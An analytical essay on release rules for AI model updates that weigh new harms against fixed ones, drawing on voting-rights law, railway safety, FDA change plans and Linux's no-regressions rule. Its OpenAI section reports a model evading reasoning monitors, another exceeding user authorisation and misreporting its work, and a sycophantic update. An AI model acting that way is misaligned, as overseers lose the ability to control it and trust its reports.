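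Voters across New Orleans, most of them white, also elected two council members. The lower court thought this unfair to black voters too. But the arrangement had existed since 1954 and the city wasn't changing it, so Section 5 didn't apply, though it could have blocked a new disadvantage of the same kind.

In later cases the U.S. Supreme Court kept the existing system as the baseline. In *City of Lockhart v. United States* (1983), it held that courts should compare a change with the system actually in use, whether or not state law had allowed that system. In *Reno v. Bossier Parish School Board* (2000), it added that if a change failed the test, the old system would remain "however discriminatory it may be". People could challenge existing discrimination under Section 2 of the Act, which has courts compare a voting system with what it ought to be. The court also worried that rejecting a map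 that made nothing worse could leave an even worse one in place.

Marshall had already answered that worry in *Beer*. New Orleans had to redraw its districts every ten years, so if the court rejected a slightly better map, the city would have to draw another. Similarly, a developer that replaces its model every month might follow a rejected update with 200 new harms with one that has 20. But no law requires the developer to try again, and delay has a downside. While the New Orleans case was in the courts, the city held no council elections, and the members elected in 1970 or their appointed successors stayed in office.

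Section 5 protected groups rather than individuals, so it did not ban every new harm. The map passed even though the black share of voters fell slightly in districts A and C. A similar test applied to users of different languages would allow the random update, which lowers everyone's risk, and block the concentrated one, however much other users gained.

The Supreme Court and Congress disagreed over how far gains for some members of a group could offset losses for others. In *Georgia v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Court let states weigh a minority's reduced ability to elect its own candidates in some districts against greater influence in others. Congress rejected that approach in 2006. The current text, in FindLaw's *52 U.S.C. § 10304*, protects minority citizens' ability to elect the candidates they prefer. It also forbids changes with any discriminatory purpose, even if they don't make things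 worse.

Section 5 remains law but has had almost no effect since *Shelby County v. Holder*. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, because it relied on data from the 1960s and early 1970s. The majority said it was not ruling on Section 5 itself, but Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that without the formula the section was "immobilized". Congress could write a new formula but hasn't. Courts can still impose a similar approval requirement on a particular place after finding that it violated the constitutional right to vote.

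The Act's protection against existing discrimination has also weakened. Karlan (2026) argues in *Bang, Bang, Bang* that the Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* threatens to dismantle a fundamental part of American civil rights law. Wang (2026) reports in *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* that state voting rights acts are among the few options left.

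Congress singled out changes because some places had kept replacing discriminatory laws with new ones as soon as courts struck them down, not because it thought new discrimination was worse than old. Each new law stayed in force until somebody proved it unlawful. Requiring approval first meant that delay no longer helped those who were discriminating. This would be a good reason to examine updates in advance if a developer repeatedly released harmful versions faster than anyone could test them. It isn't a reason to set λ above 1 for a developer acting in good faith, since delaying that developer's update would leave the 600 in danger.

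### Safer in total

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). As the European railway standard EN 50126 describes it, a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems. Because the requirement applies to overall safety, designers may accept more of one danger in return for less of another.

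The update passes GAMAB because it reduces injuries from 1,000 to 600. The version that concentrates the new harms on users of one language also passes, as would an update that prevented 200 injuries and caused 200 others. GAMAB allows harm to shift between groups as long as the total doesn't rise. It limits what a developer may release but doesn't require anyone to replace an old system with a safer one.

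EN 50126 describes a German alternative, minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die and limits how much a technical system may add to an individual's risk of dying, usually to 1 in 100,000 a year. A limit like this would stop a developer from concentrating too much danger on one language's users, however many other people benefited. But it would apply equally to users whom the old version already put in that much danger, so it doesn't favour the status quo either.

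Adding up dangers is easiest to accept when the same people face all of them. A regular train passenger who faces slightly more risk on the platform may face less on the train. But a user who asks about medication in one language doesn't benefit from safer answers in another. Railways also have long accident records, while a developer may not know how many people its old version injures.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers skip some of the usual work, such as bringing in outside evaluators, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rule is in the code's safety chapter, which covers very large-scale risks, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI,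 and harmful manipulation.

The new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm and its scores on relevant tests show no meaningful increase in risk. The developer must also know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. The developer compares each risk separately, so better protection against cyberattacks can't make up for more help with biological weapons. Within each risk, the comparison doesn't depend on who would be hurt.

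A model that fails the comparison can still go on sale after a full assessment. Under the code, the comparison with the old model determines how much testing the new one needs, not whether new harms weigh more than existing ones. This use of the comparison is sensible for ordinary updates too. If a new version behaves like the old one on questions about doses, the developer can test something else instead. But wrong doses aren't among the code's main risks, and a comparison by type of risk wouldn't show that an update had made things worse only for users of one language.

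### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system for products that keep changing. A company normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

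The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe three things:

- the specific changes the company intends to make
- how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update
- the benefits and risks of those changes, and how the company will control the risks

Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the software then finds more bleeds and keeps false alarms within a stated limit. If a retrained version doesn't meet both conditions, the company can't release it under the plan.

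In the guidance, the FDA asks for test data that represent the intended patients, including by age, sex, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and for an assessment of unintended bias. These checks could catch an update like the one in Microsoft Research's example, which made a diagnosis model worse for older patients, but they don't prohibit every update that makes a model worse for some group. The company proposes the criteria, and the FDA decides whether they are good enough for that device. A plan could forbid any loss of accuracy for older patients, or allow a small one in return for a large improvement elsewhere.

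Average scores for each group can also hide negative flips, so a plan that limited these flips too would come closer to a rule about new harms.

The choice of baseline matters when there are many updates. If a plan let each update lower accuracy for older patients by up to one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could lower it by ten points. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this. When another company seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change plan, the law similarly requires a comparison with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

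The reasoning behind these plans applies well to model updates. Reviewing every change from scratch delays improvements, while allowing any change exposes patients to new mistakes, so it helps to agree on the tests before anyone knows how the update will score. But the FDA can judge a plan for a brain-scan device because the device does one task and specialists can check its answers. A general chatbot has many uses, and it usually falls outside these rules unless its developer intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A developer could still write a similar plan for a narrow part of the model's use, such as questions about doses in each language it supports.

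## Which rules for releasing updates follow?

Developers have to decide about updates even though nobody has agreed on λ. The strictest rule in everyday use is the first rule of developing the Linux kernel, the core program that lets other software use a computer's hardware: "We don't cause regressions." Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, enforces it himself. According to the kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions*, a regression occurs when something that ran fine on one version of the kernel works worse, or not at all, on a newer one.

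### The Linux rule

Developers may change how the Linux kernel behaves as long as nothing people use stops working. A failed test is only a warning, but a complaint from a real user normally means someone has to fix the problem. Developers may not break something else to fix a bug. In a 2018 message that appears in Leemhuis's *[PATCH v1] docs* (2026), Torvalds argued that the user might have taken the old bug into account or never noticed it, and that the kernel worked for that user either way.

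The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* gives two main reasons for the rule, both quoted from Torvalds. The first is that people should be able to upgrade without fear, because otherwise they will hesitate to try new kernels. The second is that before the rule, developers kept repeating a cycle of "fix two bugs, introduce one new one". For example, repairs to the code that puts computers to sleep and wakes them up would fix one machine and break another.

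If all bugs are equally bad, fixing two and introducing one is a net improvement for anyone who counts a new harm as less than twice as bad as an existing one (the break-even λ is 2). Torvalds still forbids it, on the grounds that people couldn't trust the result and developers weren't making progress. Someone who weighs new and existing harms equally (λ = 1) could accept those reasons too. The earlier example of ten updates in a row had a similar problem, since the later updates caused about as many harms as they fixed.

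The rule relies more on quick repair than on prevention. Developers may make a change that has a small risk of breaking something if they warn other developers. Once a user complains, Torvalds wants a fast fix, often a "revert and rethink", which means removing the change and trying again later. He suggests a week as a rule of thumb when developers know which change caused the problem. According to the documentation, developers should fix problems that are severe or affect many people within two or three days, and most others within about three weeks. In 2019, Torvalds reverted a change that wasn't itself faulty. The change made the kernel much better at reading and writing data, but this exposed an old bug elsewhere and made an upgrade fail for one user.

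There are a few exceptions. Developers may break things to fix a security problem if they can find no other way, which the documentation calls "the lesser evil". They may also let a regression stand if it affects very few people, especially if those people have an easy way around it, or if users report it so late that most people now rely on the new behaviour. In one message Torvalds put that limit at a year or more, which is one possible answer to how long a new version must be in use before it becomes the starting point.

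### Why the rule transfers poorly to AI models

Programs use the kernel through a limited set of functions, and people usually notice when their Wi-Fi stops working, but nobody can list everything a language model does for a million users. Every update that Sheng and Lu measured got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. A developer that allowed no regressions, and counted each of these errors as one, could release none of those updates.

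Part of a model update is also much harder to undo. Kernel developers can find a faulty change by bisection. They test a version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, then repeat this on whichever half contains the fault. With 1,000 changes, that takes about ten tests, and they can often reverse the faulty change and keep the other 999. When a language model gives a wrong dose, there is no single change to reverse, because training adjusts parameters that all its answers share. The developer could retrain the model without one ingredient of the training, but each attempt is expensive, and the fault may come from a combination of ingredients. When OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update in April 2025, it had to restore the whole previous version, including its older handling of memory and its less recent data.

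Acting on complaints works when an update breaks Wi-Fi, because a fix gives the user back what she lost. But a user who gets a wrong dose may not notice until it has injured her, and restoring the old version won't heal her. So for serious harms, developers need to do more before release than the Linux rule requires.

One of Torvalds's reasons, that fear of updates keeps people on outdated versions, doesn't apply to hosted models either. People can refuse to install a new kernel or download new weights, but the developer of a hosted model can replace it for everyone at once. Users who fear updates might still switch to a competitor.

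A developer could apply the Linux rule to a small part of a model's behaviour. It might keep a list of 2,000 questions about common drugs that the old version answers correctly nearly every time, and refuse to release any version that reliably gets one of them wrong. This would catch some dangerous flips without banning every flip, though it would miss flips on questions that aren't on the list.

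### What OpenAI has done

Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

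OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI quickly reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. It began the full rollback the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users. With that many users, even a harm that affected one in a million each week would affect 500 people.

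The failure is a warning to anyone who wants to decide by total harm, because OpenAI was counting signals such as thumbs-up ratings instead. People may give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them into a bad decision. After the rollback, the company promised that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release even when A/B results looked good. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for deception and invented facts to track progress.

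More recent releases have also had mixed results. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI says the model is significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, could rely on that reasoning less than before. Under adversarial conditions, the model could sometimes evade the monitors.

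OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite that decline. Whether such a trade reduces harm depends on how much misbehaviour monitors miss. Suppose an old model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 90 cases, so 10 get through. If a new model misbehaves 50 times and monitors catch 35, 15 get through, five more than before.

Later that month OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its planned October release. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model had improved on "laziness". But it fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on accurately telling them what it had done. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was worse than its predecessor in both areas. It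 would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

This doesn't show that OpenAI gives new harms extra weight. A lazy model is mostly an inconvenience, whereas one that exceeds its authority and misreports its work could do serious damage. If the new version would have caused more harm in total, a developer with a λ of 1 would have withheld it too. Jain also said the model didn't meet OpenAI's "bar", which suggests a fixed standard. Such a standard applies to the old version too, so a developer that uses one should check whether its current model would pass.

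Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI probably decided correctly but that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such decisions. Whoever decides, it would help if developers published their release rules before running the tests. Otherwise a company can adjust its standard after seeing the results, and outsiders can't tell.

OpenAI's arrangements for keeping old versions have mostly helped people plan rather than kept them safe. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, individuals got 15 days' notice, while organisations could keep the model for longer. Software developers can get months of notice. None of this depended on who was safer with the old version, so people who relied on GPT-4o for medication advice got no more time than other individual users.

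### Five rules for the million users

The table applies five possible rules to the running example. In the random version, the 200 new harms could fall on anyone. In the concentrated version, they all fall on the 50,000 people who use the model in one language.

| Rule | Ethical view behind it | Random version | Concentrated version | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total harm | Equal harms count equally | Release | Release | Harm can pile up on one group |
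| No new harm | Helping some never justifies harming others | Keep old version | Keep old version | Old harms continue, and almost no update passes |
| Penalty weight | Doing harm needs more justification than allowing it | Release if λ is below 3 | Release if λ is below 3 | Nobody knows the right λ |
| Cap on any identifiable group's added risk | A change must be justifiable to each person in advance | Release | Keep old version | Developers may not check the right groups |
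| Veto on severe new harms | Rights against grave harm are especially strong | Release unless the injuries are severe | Release unless the injuries are severe | More people may suffer severe harm |

Choosing the version with the lowest total number of injuries is the easiest of these rules to apply, because an A/B test can estimate both totals without showing who was harmed. This rule selects the new version, which causes 600 injuries instead of 1,000, even though users of one language face nine times their old risk. It would still select the new version if all 200 new injuries occurred in a single village.

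A ban on new harms protects the 200 people but leaves 400 more people injured than the update would. Developers also could not show that an update complied with the ban. If testers ran 3,000 conversations and found no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as the old version's entire injury rate of 0.1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million conversations.

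A penalty weight is hard to choose. Foot's hospital case implies a λ above 5 for deaths, parents in the vaccine experiments acted as if it were about 2, and consequentialists say 1. A developer can still use the rule without picking a number by working out the break-even λ and checking whether any plausible λ would change the decision. Nearly everyone who accepts some trade would release an update with a break-even value of 30, while one with a value of 1.2 would pass only if new harms deserve almost no extra weight. The developer needs to argue about λ only when the break-even value falls in between, as it does in the example. It also needs an estimate of how many people the update newly harms, which an A/B test alone can't provide.

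The cap in the table forbids any update that raises an identifiable group's risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the random version, everybody's risk falls, so the update passes. In the concentrated version, the risk for users of the language rises by 0.4 points, so the update fails. The cap resembles ex ante contractualism but is cruder because it doesn't depend on what other people gain. It would block the concentrated update even if that update saved 10,000 other people.

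A cap also works only for groups that the developer checks. If the new harms fell on people with kidney disease, who use the model in every language, a comparison by language could miss them. Checking more groups produces more false alarms. If the developer tests 200 groups and each has a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, about ten will look worse even if nothing has changed, so the developer has to retest those groups before acting. As with the FDA's plans for medical devices, the developer should also compare each update with the same fixed version, so that small increases in harm can't add up.

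Under a veto, the developer decides in advance which harms are too grave to impose, such as death or permanent injury. If the wrong doses in the example put people in hospital for two days, the veto doesn't apply, and the developer in the table is assumed to go by the total. If the wrong doses destroy people's kidneys, the developer keeps the old version. But the 600 unfixed harms are just as bad as the 200 new ones, so the veto would leave 400 more people with ruined kidneys. A veto is easier to defend when the new harms are graver than the old ones, as when an update fixes 600 rashes and causes 200 deaths. A developer with a λ of 1 would reject that update too, because they would count a death as far worse than a rash.

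In practice, a veto can apply only to failures that somebody finds, so a developer could pass more easily by testing less, unless the rule also requires a minimum amount of testing.

### The harm that continues during delay

Four of the five rules can require a developer to keep the old version, but they don't specify for how long. If the injury figures are yearly, each month of delay leads to about 33 more injuries.

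Delaying an update to repair it involves the same choice on a smaller scale. A month's delay leaves 50 harms unfixed and avoids about 17 new ones, which is still a ratio of 3 to 1. If the repair takes equally long either way, the developer should release the update now and repair it while people are using it if λ is below 3, and finish the repair first if λ is above 3. A developer that tends to lose interest in a problem after release has a further reason to wait, or to commit publicly to a date for the repair.

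Delaying an update to test it is easier to justify because the developer's figures may be wrong. Suppose the update might have a hidden fault that would cause 3,000 extra injuries a year, and that either a month of testing or a month of use would reveal it. Releasing the update a month early prevents 33 injuries if it is sound and causes 250 if it is faulty. Even with a λ of 1, the developer should test first if it thinks a fault is more than about 12% likely.

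### Leaving one group on the old version

In the concentrated version, the developer can leave the 50,000 users of the affected language on the old model and move everyone else to the new one.

| | Everyone on old version | Everyone on new version | Language group on old, others on new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured in the language group | 25 | 225 | 25 |
| Injured among everyone else | 975 | 375 | 375 |
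| Total injured | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Newly harmed | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Under all five rules, the split is either better than both other options or permitted. It has the lowest total, raises nobody's risk and harms nobody new, so λ makes no difference.

Similarly, Linux developers sometimes add a change that they know will break something, but switch it off by default. The Linux kernel documentation gives the example of a security feature that blocks functions often abused by malware but needed by a few rarely used applications. People who use those applications leave it off, and everyone else can turn it on.

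The split is harder in the random case, where there is no group to keep on the old version. The developer would have to predict which individual requests the new version will get wrong, and Sheng and Lu had little success when they tried to do that.

### What the split costs

Running two versions means paying for extra computing power and staff. It results in 200 fewer injuries than moving everyone to the new version, so the developer should ask whether the same money could prevent more injuries if spent differently, such as on paying pharmacists to check answers in that language. The costs also grow if this is repeated. If each of five updates keeps a different group on the previous version, the developer has six versions to run, test and protect.

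Old versions can be easier to attack. If the developer had made the new version more resistant to jailbreaks, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, anyone could still reach the more vulnerable old version by writing in the affected language. The people at risk from that might not use the model at all. The developer could reduce the danger by running the same safety filters on both versions and by sending only questions about medication to the old one, which would also let the 50,000 users benefit from the new version's other improvements.

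A developer can easily detect a user's language, but not whether the user belongs to other groups. If the new version were worse for people with kidney disease, the developer would have to ask users about their health or guess from their conversations. Some people would rather not say, and others don't know they are ill.

Imperfect sorting can still prevent most of the new injuries and keep most of the fixes. Suppose the developer correctly keeps 90% of the affected group on the old version but also keeps 2% of everyone else there by mistake. The update then newly harms 20 people instead of 200 and fixes 588 cases instead of 600. The total is 432 injuries, and the break-even λ rises from 3 to 29.4.

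A more serious worry is that the arrangement will become permanent. The old version still injures 25 people in the language group, and after the emergency the developer may have little commercial reason to improve a model that only 5% of its customers use. The group's risk of 0.05% is already higher than the 0.039% that everyone else now faces. If later updates cut other people's risk to 0.01% while the group's stays the same, the 50,000 people in the group could fairly complain of neglect, though not of being made worse off. The developer should therefore set a date for giving them a new version that is at least as safe for them, and tell them in the meantime which version they have.

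The split also makes less sense when the old version endangers people other than the user. Users attached to the sycophantic GPT-4o might have asked to keep it, but a model that encourages a user's anger can endanger the person they are angry with.

### Releasing in stages

Many developers give an update to a small share of users first. In the example, the update has a hidden fault that would cause 3,000 extra injuries a year if released to everyone. If the developer starts with 1% of its users, the fault causes between two and three extra injuries in the first month instead of 250. However, the other 99% of users wait longer for the update's benefit.

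A small first stage reveals common problems but is poor at revealing rare ones. Among 10,000 users, the old version would injure about ten people a year and the new one about six. After a month the developer would expect less than one injury from either, so it would learn almost nothing about which version is safer. To find rare dangers, it has to compare the two versions' answers to the same stored requests. A first stage also won't expose a problem that nobody is looking for. For example, OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small number of users first and concluded that they liked it.

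Who gets an update first also matters. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to let some users volunteer to try updates early. Volunteers accept the risk knowingly, which partly answers the objection to harming them. But the enthusiasts who volunteer may not resemble the people most at risk, such as patients who rarely use the model and trust whatever it tells them.

Some staged releases are meant to protect outsiders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before offering it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. The model might be able to find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step help. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says businesses got it first so they could address such weaknesses. Releasing the model in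 this order reduces the new harm itself, because the people who could suffer it have time to prepare.

### Notice and a choice of version

OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It has since promised to announce subtle updates too and to describe their known limitations. A specific warning can prevent injuries. If the developer told users of the affected language not to rely on the new version for doses, and this led half of the 200 to ask a pharmacist, the update would newly harm 100 people and the break-even λ would rise to 6. But a developer that knows enough to write such a warning could instead leave the group on the old version, which would also protect people who never read announcements.

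The same is true of letting people choose. Suppose the developer moves everyone to the new version but lets users of the affected language switch back, and 10% of them do. If they are no more at risk than the rest, this prevents only about 20 of the 200 new injuries. Keeping the group on the old version by default, while letting people leave it, prevents nearly all 200.

Letting users choose between versions is more useful when they can judge the difference themselves. A user can tell whether she prefers the old version's tone, and she bears most of the consequences if she is wrong, but she can't easily tell which version is more accurate about a drug she has never taken.

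### Deciding in advance when to go back

Before releasing an update, a developer can choose a rollback trigger, which is a test result that will make them restore the old version. Triggers are useful because people who have worked on a change may be reluctant to give it up. Torvalds has noticed this in kernel developers, who sometimes see reverting as too drastic.

The trigger for a rollback has to take account of the people the update helped. In the running example, a full rollback would newly harm 600 people to protect 200, so discovering the 200 new injuries shouldn't set one off. A better trigger is evidence that the new version is more dangerous overall. If it is more dangerous only for one group, the developer can restore the old version for that group alone.

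Rollback triggers also need to work early. The Linux kernel documentation warns that a change that was easy to undo can become impossible to undo within days or weeks, because other software has started to rely on it. People likewise form habits around a new model. A developer could announce a two-week trial during which the old version remains the baseline and is kept ready to run. Two weeks is arbitrary, but publishing an end date would settle in advance when a rollback stops counting as the end of a test and starts counting as a new change that harms people. Injuries can take months to come to light, so the trigger should depend on something that can be checked sooner, such as the model's answers to a fixed set of questions about doses.

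### Whom to help first after release

Once everyone is on the new version, it injures 600 people a year, including 200 who are newly harmed and 400 whom the old version would also have injured. A developer that can work on only one of the two faults at a time has to choose which to repair first. Linux developers put regressions ahead of almost all other work, except for severe problems such as security holes and lost data.

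Suppose the new fault takes two weeks to repair and the old one takes three. Repairing the old fault first leads to about 42 injuries before both repairs are finished, compared with about 46 if the new one is repaired first. A developer with a λ of 1 would therefore start with the old fault, but one that gives the newly harmed a weight above about 1.33 would start with the new one. If the new fault took only one week to repair, it should come first even at a λ of 1.

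New faults may often be quicker to repair, because the old version still gives the right answers and the developer can use them as training examples. A fairness argument for repairing new faults first doesn't depend on how bad the new harms are. The developer released the update knowing that some people would be harmed to make others safer, and it may never be able to identify those people or compensate them with money. Repairing the new fault first is one way to make up for the harm, though in this example it adds about four injuries to the total.
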